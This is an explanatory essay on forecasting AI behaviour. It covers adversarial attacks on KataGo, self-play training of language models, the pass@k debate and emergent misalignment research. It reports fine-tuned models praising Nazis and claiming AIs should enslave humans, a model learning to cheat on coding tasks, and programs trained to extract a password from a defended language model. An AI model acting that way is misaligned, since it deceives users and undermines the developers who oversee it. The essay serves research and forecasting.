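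The researchers then trained a new adversary against KataGo with the passing rule in place. The training produced a different strategy and took about 2,200 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

### The ring

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of a Go board form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. The diagram shows a simplified version of the adversary's plan just before the capture. X is a KataGo stone, O is an adversary stone and * is an empty point.

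```
. O O O O O .
O X X X X X O
O X * O O X O
O X O O O X O
O X O O O X O
O X X X X X O
. O O O O O .
```

KataGo's stones form a closed ring around a group of the adversary's stones, with more of the adversary's stones outside. The point marked * is the last liberty for both the ring and the inner group. If KataGo plays there, it captures the eight inner stones and saves the ring. If the adversary plays there first, it captures all of the ring's 16 stones.

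In a game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the adversary's opening was so poor that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began a small group that was already lost by normal standards, and KataGo's stones gradually formed a ring around it. From move 74, the adversary spent more than 100 moves surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move until move 189, when the adversary made its capture unavoidable. In games like this one, KataGo's estimate of its winning chance was typically above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before.

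David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the network may count a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone, and that in a ring it can't tell when the count has returned to its starting point. It would then count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. When they broke a ring by changing the colour of one stone, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, even though the real situation on the board was almost the same. This shows that the ring matters, but it doesn't show that repeated counting is the reason.

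### Results against KataGo and other programs

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all these games. More search helped KataGo, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end home hardware. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions where it had made its losing mistake, it still chose a losing move every time.

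Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays above the best humans once it searches more than 128 visits. They got this estimate by chaining results between programs, assuming that a player who beats a stronger opponent will also beat a weaker one. The adversary breaks that assumption by beating KataGo but losing to novices. It played over 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server, and earned a beginner's rank of about 17 kyu. But there is little doubt that KataGo is superhuman in ordinary games, because the chain starts from a solid result. ELF OpenGo, an older program, had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

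Without further training, the same adversary won 6% of its games against Leela Zero, another strong program, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a novice-level player would normally win none.

People did much better with the plan. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked program on KGS, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. *Human games*, the project's page of game records, also lists six wins in nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* and Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported the 14 wins as a victory over KataGo, but the opponent was a customised version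 that someone else ran.

Pelrine's results show that the adversary had found a general plan. An exact sequence of moves that happened to confuse one network would not have worked against several programs, or for a person who had to adapt it to each game.

### Why self-play left the weakness in place

In theory, self-play in a two-player zero-sum game can produce a strategy with no weakness to exploit. Game theorists measure the worst case by exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent gains against a strategy π compared with the value of the game:

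exploitability(π) = max u(σ, π) − v

Here u(σ, π) is the win rate of an opponent using strategy σ, the maximum is over all σ, and v is the win rate when both sides play perfectly. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. If the players take each colour equally often, v is 50%, so a 97% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits would mean that its exploitability at that setting was at least 47 percentage points.

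One form of self-play that approaches zero is fictitious play. In each round, a player finds the best response to the opponent's average strategy so far, then mixes that response into their own average:

new average = (k × old average + best response) / (k + 1)

where k is the number of rounds already played. In a finite game, the exploitability of the averages approaches zero as k grows without limit. The guarantee requires best responses that are exact, or errors that shrink to nothing, and those responses have to cover every position an opponent could bring about.

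KataGo's training met none of these conditions. Each update made a small improvement based on a sample of games, mostly between copies of the current network. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games. At 300 moves each, those games would contain 17 billion positions. Go has about 10^172, so the network has to generalise to the rest.

More self-play games might not have helped much, because both copies of the network misjudge rings in the same way. A copy that could attack a ring rates the attack as hopeless, so it rarely tries, and the network rarely learns that rings can be captured. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, similarly suggest that playing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration and leave a program stuck.

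*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) counted how often this kind of training reached each position in Connect Four and Pentago, two board games much smaller than Go. The counts followed a power law, with a few positions coming up very often and a great many hardly appearing. The paper did not test Go, but a similar pattern there would leave the network with little practice in positions that competent players avoid.

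### What anyone could have foreseen

KataGo was certain to have some weakness, since nobody can compute perfect play in Go, but it was unclear whether anyone could find one with modest resources. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Czarnecki and colleagues had given a theoretical reason to expect this in 2020, arguing that in games like Go, rock-paper-scissors relationships become rarer as players improve.

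Gleave and colleagues gave the clearest earlier warning in 2019, when they trained adversaries against simulated humanoid robots. The robots had learned through self-play in a zero-sum contest, but they lost to opponents trained to make them perform badly. The robots were weaker than humans at their tasks, so lack of skill could plausibly explain their losses. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo partly to test that explanation.

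AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol in the fourth game of their match was a much weaker hint. A program with an 80% chance of winning each game should lose about one in five, so the score alone was not evidence of a hidden flaw.

KataGo's own record was more informative. Go programs were known to misread ladders, a simple chasing pattern that beginners learn early, and sometimes failed to detect that a very large group was about to die. Wu had given KataGo hand-written aids for both problems. A board position built by Michael Dennis, one of the researchers, inspired the project. Black can always win from it with a simple strategy, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time.

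On that evidence, a forecaster in early 2022 could have given a fairly high probability that an adversary trained with little compute would beat KataGo at superhuman settings. The forecaster might also have guessed that KataGo would misjudge whether a large group would survive. Nobody appears to have published either forecast. The ring would have been harder to predict. Wang and colleagues list rings among known weak spots, but say they learned of this weakness only after training the adversary, and that nobody had known it could be exploited consistently.

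### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions that contained rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the updated network, even when KataGo's search was limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the updated network, and the adversary began winning again.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the second, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, and Wu had suspected that this local processing caused the weakness.

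| Defended program | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits |

All the attacks in the table used rings of varying size, shape and position. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, because capturing the inner group defeats all of them. An adversary with a different plan also won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. It created positions where KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

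The defences had some effect. A separate adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The nine-round program was also weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo. Training the transformer's adversary took more than four times as much computing as training the transformer program itself, which makes that result less damning. The result still makes convolutional networks an unlikely sole cause of the weakness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a hybrid of the two designs, which Tseng and colleagues report was more robust but still vulnerable.

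Tseng and colleagues now think self-play is a likely cause of the weakness, but they did not test this. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar's league did, or using methods that aim directly at an equilibrium. The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, so later versions may be harder to beat. No public result appears to show a top Go program withstanding a newly trained adversary.

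### Average strength and rare positions

A simple calculation shows why KataGo's rating gave no warning. Suppose a program wins 90% of ordinary games but only 3% of games in which a vulnerable ring appears. If a share f of its games contain such a ring, its overall win rate is

(1 − f) × 90% + f × 3%

If ordinary opponents produce a ring once in 100,000 games, the program's overall win rate is 89.999%. Fixing the weakness would raise it by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, which is too little to detect with any realistic number of test games. But an opponent who produces a ring in every game reduces the win rate to 3%.

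A forecast based on average strength therefore holds only for opponents like those in the games used to measure it. In 2022, it was safe to predict that KataGo would beat any professional who played normally, but not that it would beat any human. Forecasters need to state which opponents they mean and whether those opponents can study the program beforehand.

Forecasting became easier once the first attack was public. Every defended program in the table lost a large share of its games to a new adversary, and the winning plan usually involved another ring. By 2024, a forecaster could have predicted with some confidence that the next defence would fail in a similar way, though researchers may be less likely to publish attacks that don't work.

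The most direct way to test a new system with no such record is to train an adversary against it. A successful attack proves the system has a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that training stopped too soon. The adversary that beat KataGo trained for 545 million steps and struggled for nearly the first 500 million whenever KataGo used search.

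## Language models that train against themselves, 2025 and 2026

A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from vast amounts of mostly human text. In 2025, researchers published several ways of applying self-play to these models. The models made large gains on mathematics and coding tests but produced little that experts would call an unfamiliar strategy. Researchers disagree about whether self-play gives a model new ways to solve problems or only makes it use existing ones more often. If it only makes the model use existing ones more often, a forecaster could learn a lot by studying the model before self-play begins.

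Much of this work builds on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. People usually supply the problems, but in self-play they come from the model itself or from a game.

### Absolute Zero: setting problems and solving them

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model write coding problems and then solve them. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one part hidden. For example, a program that reverses a list and drops the first item turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 1]. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples. Python runs the code and checks the answers. The researchers started with a single program, which returned its input unchanged.

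The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on r, the solver's success rate over several attempts:

reward = 1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1

If the solver succeeds twice in eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.75. It earns nothing for a problem that the solver always or never solves. According to the paper, problems of moderate difficulty earn the most, but this formula gives the highest reward to the hardest problems that the solver solves at least once.

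Noam Brown, who co-developed Libratus, has explained why the proposer needs such a rule, in remarks quoted by the investment firm Amplify Partners. If the proposer simply won whenever the solver lost, it would set impossible problems. If it earned a reward when the solver succeeded half the time, it could flip a coin and ask the solver to guess the result. Zhao and colleagues accept only programs that give the same output each time, but they check this by running each program just twice, so a coin flip would pass half the time.

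Training a 7-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family with this method raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the previous best result among comparable models, all of which were trained on human-written problems. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the training used only code. Models with 3 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7 and 13.2 points. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from a method that used human-written problems, so the benefit depends heavily on the starting model.

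The researchers were surprised that the models began to write step-by-step plans as comments in their code, and that the Llama version sometimes wrote worrying chains of reasoning, described in the paper as an "uh-oh moment". Human programmers often plan in comments, and the models had learned from human code before this training began. The "zero" in the title refers only to the self-play stage.

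### SPIRAL: playing text games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a model play both sides of three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game. On each turn, the model wrote out its reasoning and then its move. The winner earned +1 and the loser −1.

Some roles are easier than others. Moving first helps in tic-tac-toe, so a win says less about the first player's skill. The researchers therefore keep a running average b of the rewards R for each game and role, and train on the difference:

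A = R − b

If the first player averages 0.4 and the second averages −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, a failure the researchers call "thinking collapse".

With the correction, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its average on eight reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%, even though the games included no mathematics problems. Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7%. A model that had already learned reasoning from a stronger model improved much less, from 60.4% to 61.8%. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model won less often at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker than a player making random moves, so part of its improvement may have come from learning to give usable answers.

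Skills transferred better here than from OpenAI's hide-and-seek game. Liu and colleagues used another language model to label the reasoning and found that the trained model worked through separate cases in 72% of late games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. Both methods are standard among humans. Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker have known optimal strategies, so the model had little room to invent new ones.

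### Foundation Model Self-Play: writing competing programs

In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) use a language model to write programs that compete with each other. The programs improve, but the language model doesn't change. In their first game, Car Tag, a fast car with a wide turning circle chases a slower but more agile opponent. Given the current programs and their results, the language model writes new pursuers and evaders, one at a time, until there are 250 on each side. If the pursuer catches the evader at step n out of 1,000, the evader scores n/1,000 and the pursuer scores 1 − n/1,000.

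The most successful version keeps an archive of programs that rewards variety as well as winning. A new program joins if the language model judges it to be really different from its neighbours. Otherwise, it must beat the most similar program to replace it.

The best programs used established techniques such as tree search and genetic algorithms, and matched or beat several human-designed ones. But the language model also wrote strong pursuers in a control experiment without being shown any results. Dharna and colleagues suspect that it had already learned these techniques from textbooks and public code.

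They therefore tried a less familiar game, in which programs try to get a secret password out of another language model protected by seven levels of defence. With feedback, the programs broke the first six levels but not the seventh, which combined earlier defences. Without feedback, they won 15% of games at levels three and four and none above that. The researchers conclude that the solutions were probably not in the language model's training data, but the experiment supports the weaker claim that the model rarely found them without feedback. They also found that defence was easier than attack. Within ten rounds, new defensive programs stopped all the attacks the researchers tested.

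### What differs from Go

Language models begin self-play with habits learned from human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. Their first attempts therefore mostly resemble things people write, and training can't reward an approach that a model never tries. Some methods also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, much as Diplodocus's training penalised departures from human play. Both features should make unfamiliar strategies rarer than in AlphaGo Zero, at least early in training.

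The need for a reliable reward also limits self-play. The rules of Go determine the result of every finished game, but no program can reliably check whether a legal argument is sound or a business plan is wise. Brown says in the same remarks that self-play is "so much harder to use in real world domains" than in two-player zero-sum games.

There is also no agreed way to decide whether a piece of reasoning is unfamiliar. A Go program chooses from at most a few hundred legal moves, and its choice can be compared with millions of past moves in databases. An argument, however, can be worded in many ways, and experts may disagree about whether two proofs use the same idea.

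### Pass@k and the dispute over new abilities

Researchers usually study new abilities by giving a model several attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt at a problem is p, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, the base model solves the first problem in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 80% of attempts and never solves the second.

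| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is much more reliable, but the base model can solve more problems if it has enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models beat their base models when given one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The researchers contrast this with Go, where reinforcement learning did find new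 strategies.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition often used to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. They found valid reasoning for five of the base model's six problems, excluding one unclear case, and for four of the trained model's six. These samples are tiny, but guessing clearly doesn't explain all the correct answers.

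Whether a move or proof counts as new or as already present can depend on k, the number of attempts the test allows. AlphaGo's model of human play gave move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000, so it would have had a 2.5% chance of choosing the move at least once in 256 attempts, but a 63% chance in 10,000. The test needs some limit, because with unlimited attempts even random typing would eventually produce every proof. Yue and colleagues argue that their limits, such as 128 or 1,024, are realistic.

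They also measured perplexity, which shows how predictable a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

A low perplexity means the text is predictable. The trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own more typical solutions, which suggests that the base model could have written them. This test used only two problems, and perplexity is an average, so it can hide a few decisive choices. If the base model gives a 90% probability to 960 tokens of a solution and 5% to the other 40, the perplexity is 1.25, not much higher than the 1.11 it would be if every token had a 90% probability. But the base model would make all 40 unlikely choices only about once in 10^52 attempts. Different wording could lead to the same solution, so the base model's chance of finding it would be higher, but perplexity can't show how much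 higher.

### Longer training and combined skills

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training runs they studied were too short. In ProRL (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks and reported that it solved some problems on which the base model had failed every time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model, by controlling the order of the problems.

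A base model that fails a problem 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of around 1%, so repeated failure does not prove that it can't solve the problem. Even so, training that turns a 1% chance into reliable success makes a large practical difference, whether or not we call the ability new.

A different reply is that training can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Yuan and colleagues reported this in 2025, but *Select and Improve* (2026) found it only under certain conditions. Models in that study had to solve chains of small algebra problems, using each answer in the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts substantially improved the performance of models that had already seen worked examples of two-part chains. Models that had learned the individual steps but never seen a chain did not improve at all.

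*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar difficulty. After reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills but mostly failed problems that required combining two of them. In most settings that needed a qualitatively new approach, accuracy remained near zero. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) suggests training on combined tasks directly, which also improved the individual skills. Training on individual skills alone may not be enough. So a forecaster can't assume that a model with two skills will learn to combine them, and needs to know whether its training included combinations.

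### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Studies from 2026 continue to find that training can narrow the range of problems a model solves. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 2.1 points at pass@1, but its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. On a test of 30 problems, that would be a drop from 20 solved to 19, which is weak support for the claim that training "finds essentially no problems it couldn't" solve before. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally, where training can commit the model to the wrong approach. Its proposed remedy preserves existing solutions but adds no new ones.

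The most informative recent experiment is in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which first tested whether reinforcement learning only makes a base model's likely answers more likely. Power sampling does this without training, by raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaling. Probabilities of 60% and 40% would become 84% and 16%. Power sampling helped on an easier mathematics test but gave no consistent gain on AIME. The sampling method may partly explain the AIME result, because the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

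The researchers then had a base model write each solution, substituting the trained model's next token only where the two models chose differently, which was at about 4% of positions.

| Who wrote the solution | Pass@1 on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model with the trained model's choices at about 4% of positions | 18.4% |
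| Trained model | 19.3% |

The mixed method recovered about 90% of the gain from training, and a single opening word accounted for more than a third of it. With 256 attempts, the mixed method solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. However, each of its attempts takes more compute because it runs both models at every step.

Both sides of the dispute can cite this result, because the base model could do nearly all the work but seldom made the decisive choices without help. Simple rules, such as inserting "Wait" to prompt the model to reconsider, did not reproduce the full benefit. Zhang and colleagues still describe the question of new abilities as debated.

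For standard training runs of the size academics publish, the evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes models use their existing approaches more often. Longer training and practice on combined tasks may produce exceptions. These studies mostly use small models and problems with a single answer, so they provide little evidence about the largest companies' training runs, or about models that act over many steps and learn from the results.

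### Open mathematical problems as a test of novelty

A solution to an open mathematical problem is the nearest equivalent to a new Go strategy. The published literature shows what experts already knew, the model has no known answer to copy, and a proof checker can confirm each step if someone writes the proof in a formal language. Open problems also avoid some of the uncertainty of pass@k, because a correct solution is new to mathematics even if the base model might have found it in a million attempts.

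A new result may rely on familiar methods. A model might solve an old problem by applying a standard technique that nobody had tried on it, or by finding a useful theorem in another field. Specialists would have to judge whether the approach was unfamiliar, as Go professionals did with move 37. They would also need to know how many problems the model attempted. If it solved one of 10,000, the result might matter a lot to mathematicians but would be a poor guide to what the model will do on the next problem.

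Self-play is also only one possible explanation for a new mathematical result. In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues had a language model write programs and used an automatic checker to score them. The search improved on the best known results for an open problem in combinatorics, although the language model didn't learn from the process. When a company announces a mathematical result without publishing its training methods, outsiders can't tell how much came from self-play, human-written problems, a large search or help from mathematicians. They can still count the result as evidence that AI systems produce new mathematics.

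Dharna and colleagues argue in *AI Finds A Way* that systems trained on rewards can create new knowledge. In one example, an algorithm proposed physics experiments that researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated. But the paper's examples come from many kinds of algorithm, so they provide little evidence about language models trained by self-play.

### What a forecaster can infer

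A forecaster can be fairly confident that reinforcement learning will make a language model more reliable on tasks that a program can check. Predicting new approaches is harder, but the forecaster could start by collecting 1,000 attempts from the base model at each of a set of problems before training begins. They could then group the attempts by approach and predict which rare but successful approaches will become common. This would be a third-level forecast, about the kind of strategy to expect.

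In Yue and colleagues' AIME test, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved, so a list of approaches sampled from the base model might cover much of what training brings out. The list would miss approaches that require many unlikely choices in a row. It would also be less useful in an open-ended domain, where the model interacts with people and other programs whose reactions aren't in the sample. Outsiders often can't make such a list because they don't have access to the base model.

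No published study appears to have recorded such a list before training and scored it afterwards, so nobody knows how well the method works. Researchers have also not yet published a self-play run on a language model, with full methods, that led to a strategy experts accept as both effective and new. To compare such a strategy with move 37, they would need to report how often the base model found it before training.

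## Emergent misalignment, 2025: when researchers were asked to predict first

In February 2025, a team of researchers announced that training language models to write insecure code had also made them give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The models did not learn through self-play, but the case is a useful comparison because, before publishing the result, the team asked other researchers what they expected. For move 37 and box surfing, most of the evidence about people's expectations comes from accounts they gave afterwards.

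### What training on insecure code did

For their main experiment, reported in *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already behaved as a helpful assistant. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a small set of 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for a flaw, and the answers never mentioned it.

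On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers had expected. They then asked it eight questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o score the answers for harmfulness. About 20% of the answers were harmful, including claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to these questions. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want. They selected the questions, so the 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would cause harm in ordinary use.

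The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, but close to zero for weaker recent models. The researchers also varied the training examples given to GPT-4o to find out what caused the effect.

| Training examples | Harmful answers on other subjects |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user did not request | About 20% |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
| Insecure code that the user requested, for example for a security class | Effect mostly disappeared |
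| Compliance with harmful requests | No similar effect |
| Number sequences written by a model told to be evil, with many numbers such as 666 | Present, and strongest when the question resembled the training format |

The code in the third row was the same as in the first, and only the user's request had changed. This suggests that the model learned something from the apparent intent behind the code.

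Owain Evans, who supervised the research, offers a partial explanation in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Human writing contains many broadly malicious characters, but hardly any who are kind and honest about everything except Python security. If training works roughly like updating a probability, then

odds after training = odds before training × how much better one character explains the examples

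Both characters would write insecure code, so the last factor is about 1. If the broadly malicious character was ten times as probable as the other before training, it would still be about ten times as probable afterwards. Evans doesn't consider this a full explanation, because neural networks can also learn very narrow habits. He suggests that weaker models show less of the effect because they may not understand that the code is flawed and that the user is being deceived.

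### The survey

The team found the effect by accident. It had trained the insecure-code models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own habits. When the researchers asked these models whether they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves low ratings, so the team checked.

When Evans announced the result, he described a survey of researchers who didn't know what the team had found. They judged how surprising each result on a long list would be, where the team had mixed its real findings with other plausible ones. According to Evans, they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility towards humans. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he calls the survey "a little survey" and says he knows of no theory that had predicted the effect.

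An important strength of the design was showing respondents the right answer. People asked an open question about what training on insecure code will do to a model may fail simply because the right answer never occurs to them, but these respondents saw it and still thought it unlikely. Mixing it with other possible results also made it harder to guess which ones the team had found.

The survey is much weaker as a measure of how wrong researchers were. The article in *Nature* says only that the findings surprised people in the field. Neither the article nor the interview reports how many people responded, how the team chose them or what their average ratings were. Surprise ratings also aren't probabilities, so they can't be used to calculate a Brier score. If respondents found most of the list highly surprising, their surprise at the real results would be weaker evidence of error.

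The team ran the survey because it already had a strange result, which also creates a selection problem. Few researchers would survey their colleagues about an experiment that had turned out as everyone expected. The survey is decent evidence that the field didn't expect this result, but it can't show how often researchers fail to predict what a model will do.

### Was it obvious?

After the announcement, some people said the result was unsurprising because a model trained to harm users in one area would naturally become harmful in others. Evans replied that researchers who did not know the result had failed to expect it. Calling the result unsurprising may be an example of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how well they could have predicted it.

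Some critics may have been better forecasters than the respondents, so the survey doesn't prove that every critic was wrong about their own expectations. But anyone who found the main result obvious should also have been able to predict the other results in the table, including that a user's request for insecure code would mostly remove the effect and that number sequences could produce it. Neither result follows from the general idea that bad training makes bad models.

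One commentator had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. He was right, but said the result still surprised him. His prediction was at the second level of detail, that something unexpected would happen, and he was surprised by the kind of behaviour that emerged.

Follow-up results were easier to predict. Soon after the announcement, Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 gave an 85% chance that the effect would also appear in a base model, one without any training as an assistant. Betley and colleagues later found it in a Qwen base model, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.02. That score somewhat overstates Claude's accuracy, because the person who asked had picked its most interesting prediction. After fine-tuning, the base model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to adjust the test by placing their questions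 inside a programming task.

### Whether the effect is fragile

Researchers could hardly be blamed for not expecting emergent misalignment if it appeared only under a few odd conditions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Emergent Mirage* that the evidence for it is less robust than earlier papers claimed. They fine-tuned one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. After the first stage, the model gave harmful answers on other subjects, as in earlier work. Just 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse the effect, and the model then resisted the second round of risky advice.

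The safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice made the model harmful again. Its apparent resistance had come largely from this unintended difference in length.

This is a good reason to distrust claims that a little safe training cures the problem. It is a weaker objection to the original finding, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. Other teams have also found the effect after training models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on bad medical advice and dangerous sports recommendations. According to Evans, researchers at Anthropic found something similar when a model learned to cheat on coding tasks in a set-up close to the company's normal training.

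The size of the effect does depend on superficial features. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote conversations containing bad advice as code without changing the advice, and rewrote insecure code as conversations. Examples written as code produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. To predict the rate, a forecaster would have needed to know the format of the training data as well as whether it contained harmful advice.

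### Predicting which questions are affected

Li and colleagues also claim that emergent misalignment is predictable before training. A language model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. For each test prompt, they calculated

distance = 1 − cos(a, c)

where a is the activations for that prompt in the model before fine-tuning, and c is the average for the training prompts. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a small distance means that the model represents the test prompt much like the training data.

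They fine-tuned models on four harmful datasets and tested them on 822 prompts from real users, chosen because a model could plausibly give a harmful answer to each. The nearer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the answers tended to be. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, it averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

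This result is impressive, but it may look stronger than it would in a real forecast. The researchers report the best-performing layer of each network, although many other layers gave similar results. They also averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which smooths out much of the variation between individual prompts. Distance failed to predict the effect of small changes, such as adding a few random tokens to the end of a question. A more complex measure did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but fitting it required harmfulness scores from the fine-tuned model.

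The bigger limitation is that the method ranks prompts by how strongly training will affect them, and the researchers already knew what effect to look for. Someone who had calculated these distances in January 2025 would have had a ranked list of prompts, but no reason to think that GPT-4o would praise Hitler in response to the first few. Now that the effect is known, the method could support proper forecasts about new datasets. Li and colleagues could test this by publishing their rankings before fine-tuning.

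Their work is evidence against one simple account, that the model switches to an evil persona. When they instructed models to act evil, the harmfulness of the answers had almost no consistent relationship with distance from the training data. A forecaster who expected a complete change of character would therefore have correctly predicted some harmful answers but been wrong about how harmfulness varied with that distance.

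### Dates and benchmark scores

Researchers have made many more forecasts about when AI will reach a given level of ability. In 2016, Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, asked 352 machine-learning researchers about 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a history essay for school. Alexander graded their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023, using the year by which the median expert gave a 50% chance of success as the forecast. Six milestones came later than forecast and six came earlier, about the split that good 50% forecasts would produce. The experts expected AI to write a good school essay by 2023, and Alexander judged that it did so that year.

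Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly different experts. This time, AI reached nine milestones sooner than the median forecast and none later. The experts had given eight of these less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey, met five milestones that the experts had expected to take four to ten years. The experts also predicted future dates for three milestones that AI had already reached, including playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker.

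Alexander suggests that the 2016 experts may have been partly lucky. Over the six years between surveys, the median expected date moved back by three years. Some experts may have named an interval that sounded reasonable, such as six years, without thinking much about the technology. Someone who always says "six years" would be exactly right in 2016 about an event that happens in 2022, but five years off in 2022 if the event happens in 2023. Question wording also mattered a great deal. In 2016, the median date for machines to outperform people at every task was 2061, but when Grace asked about automating every occupation, it was 2138.

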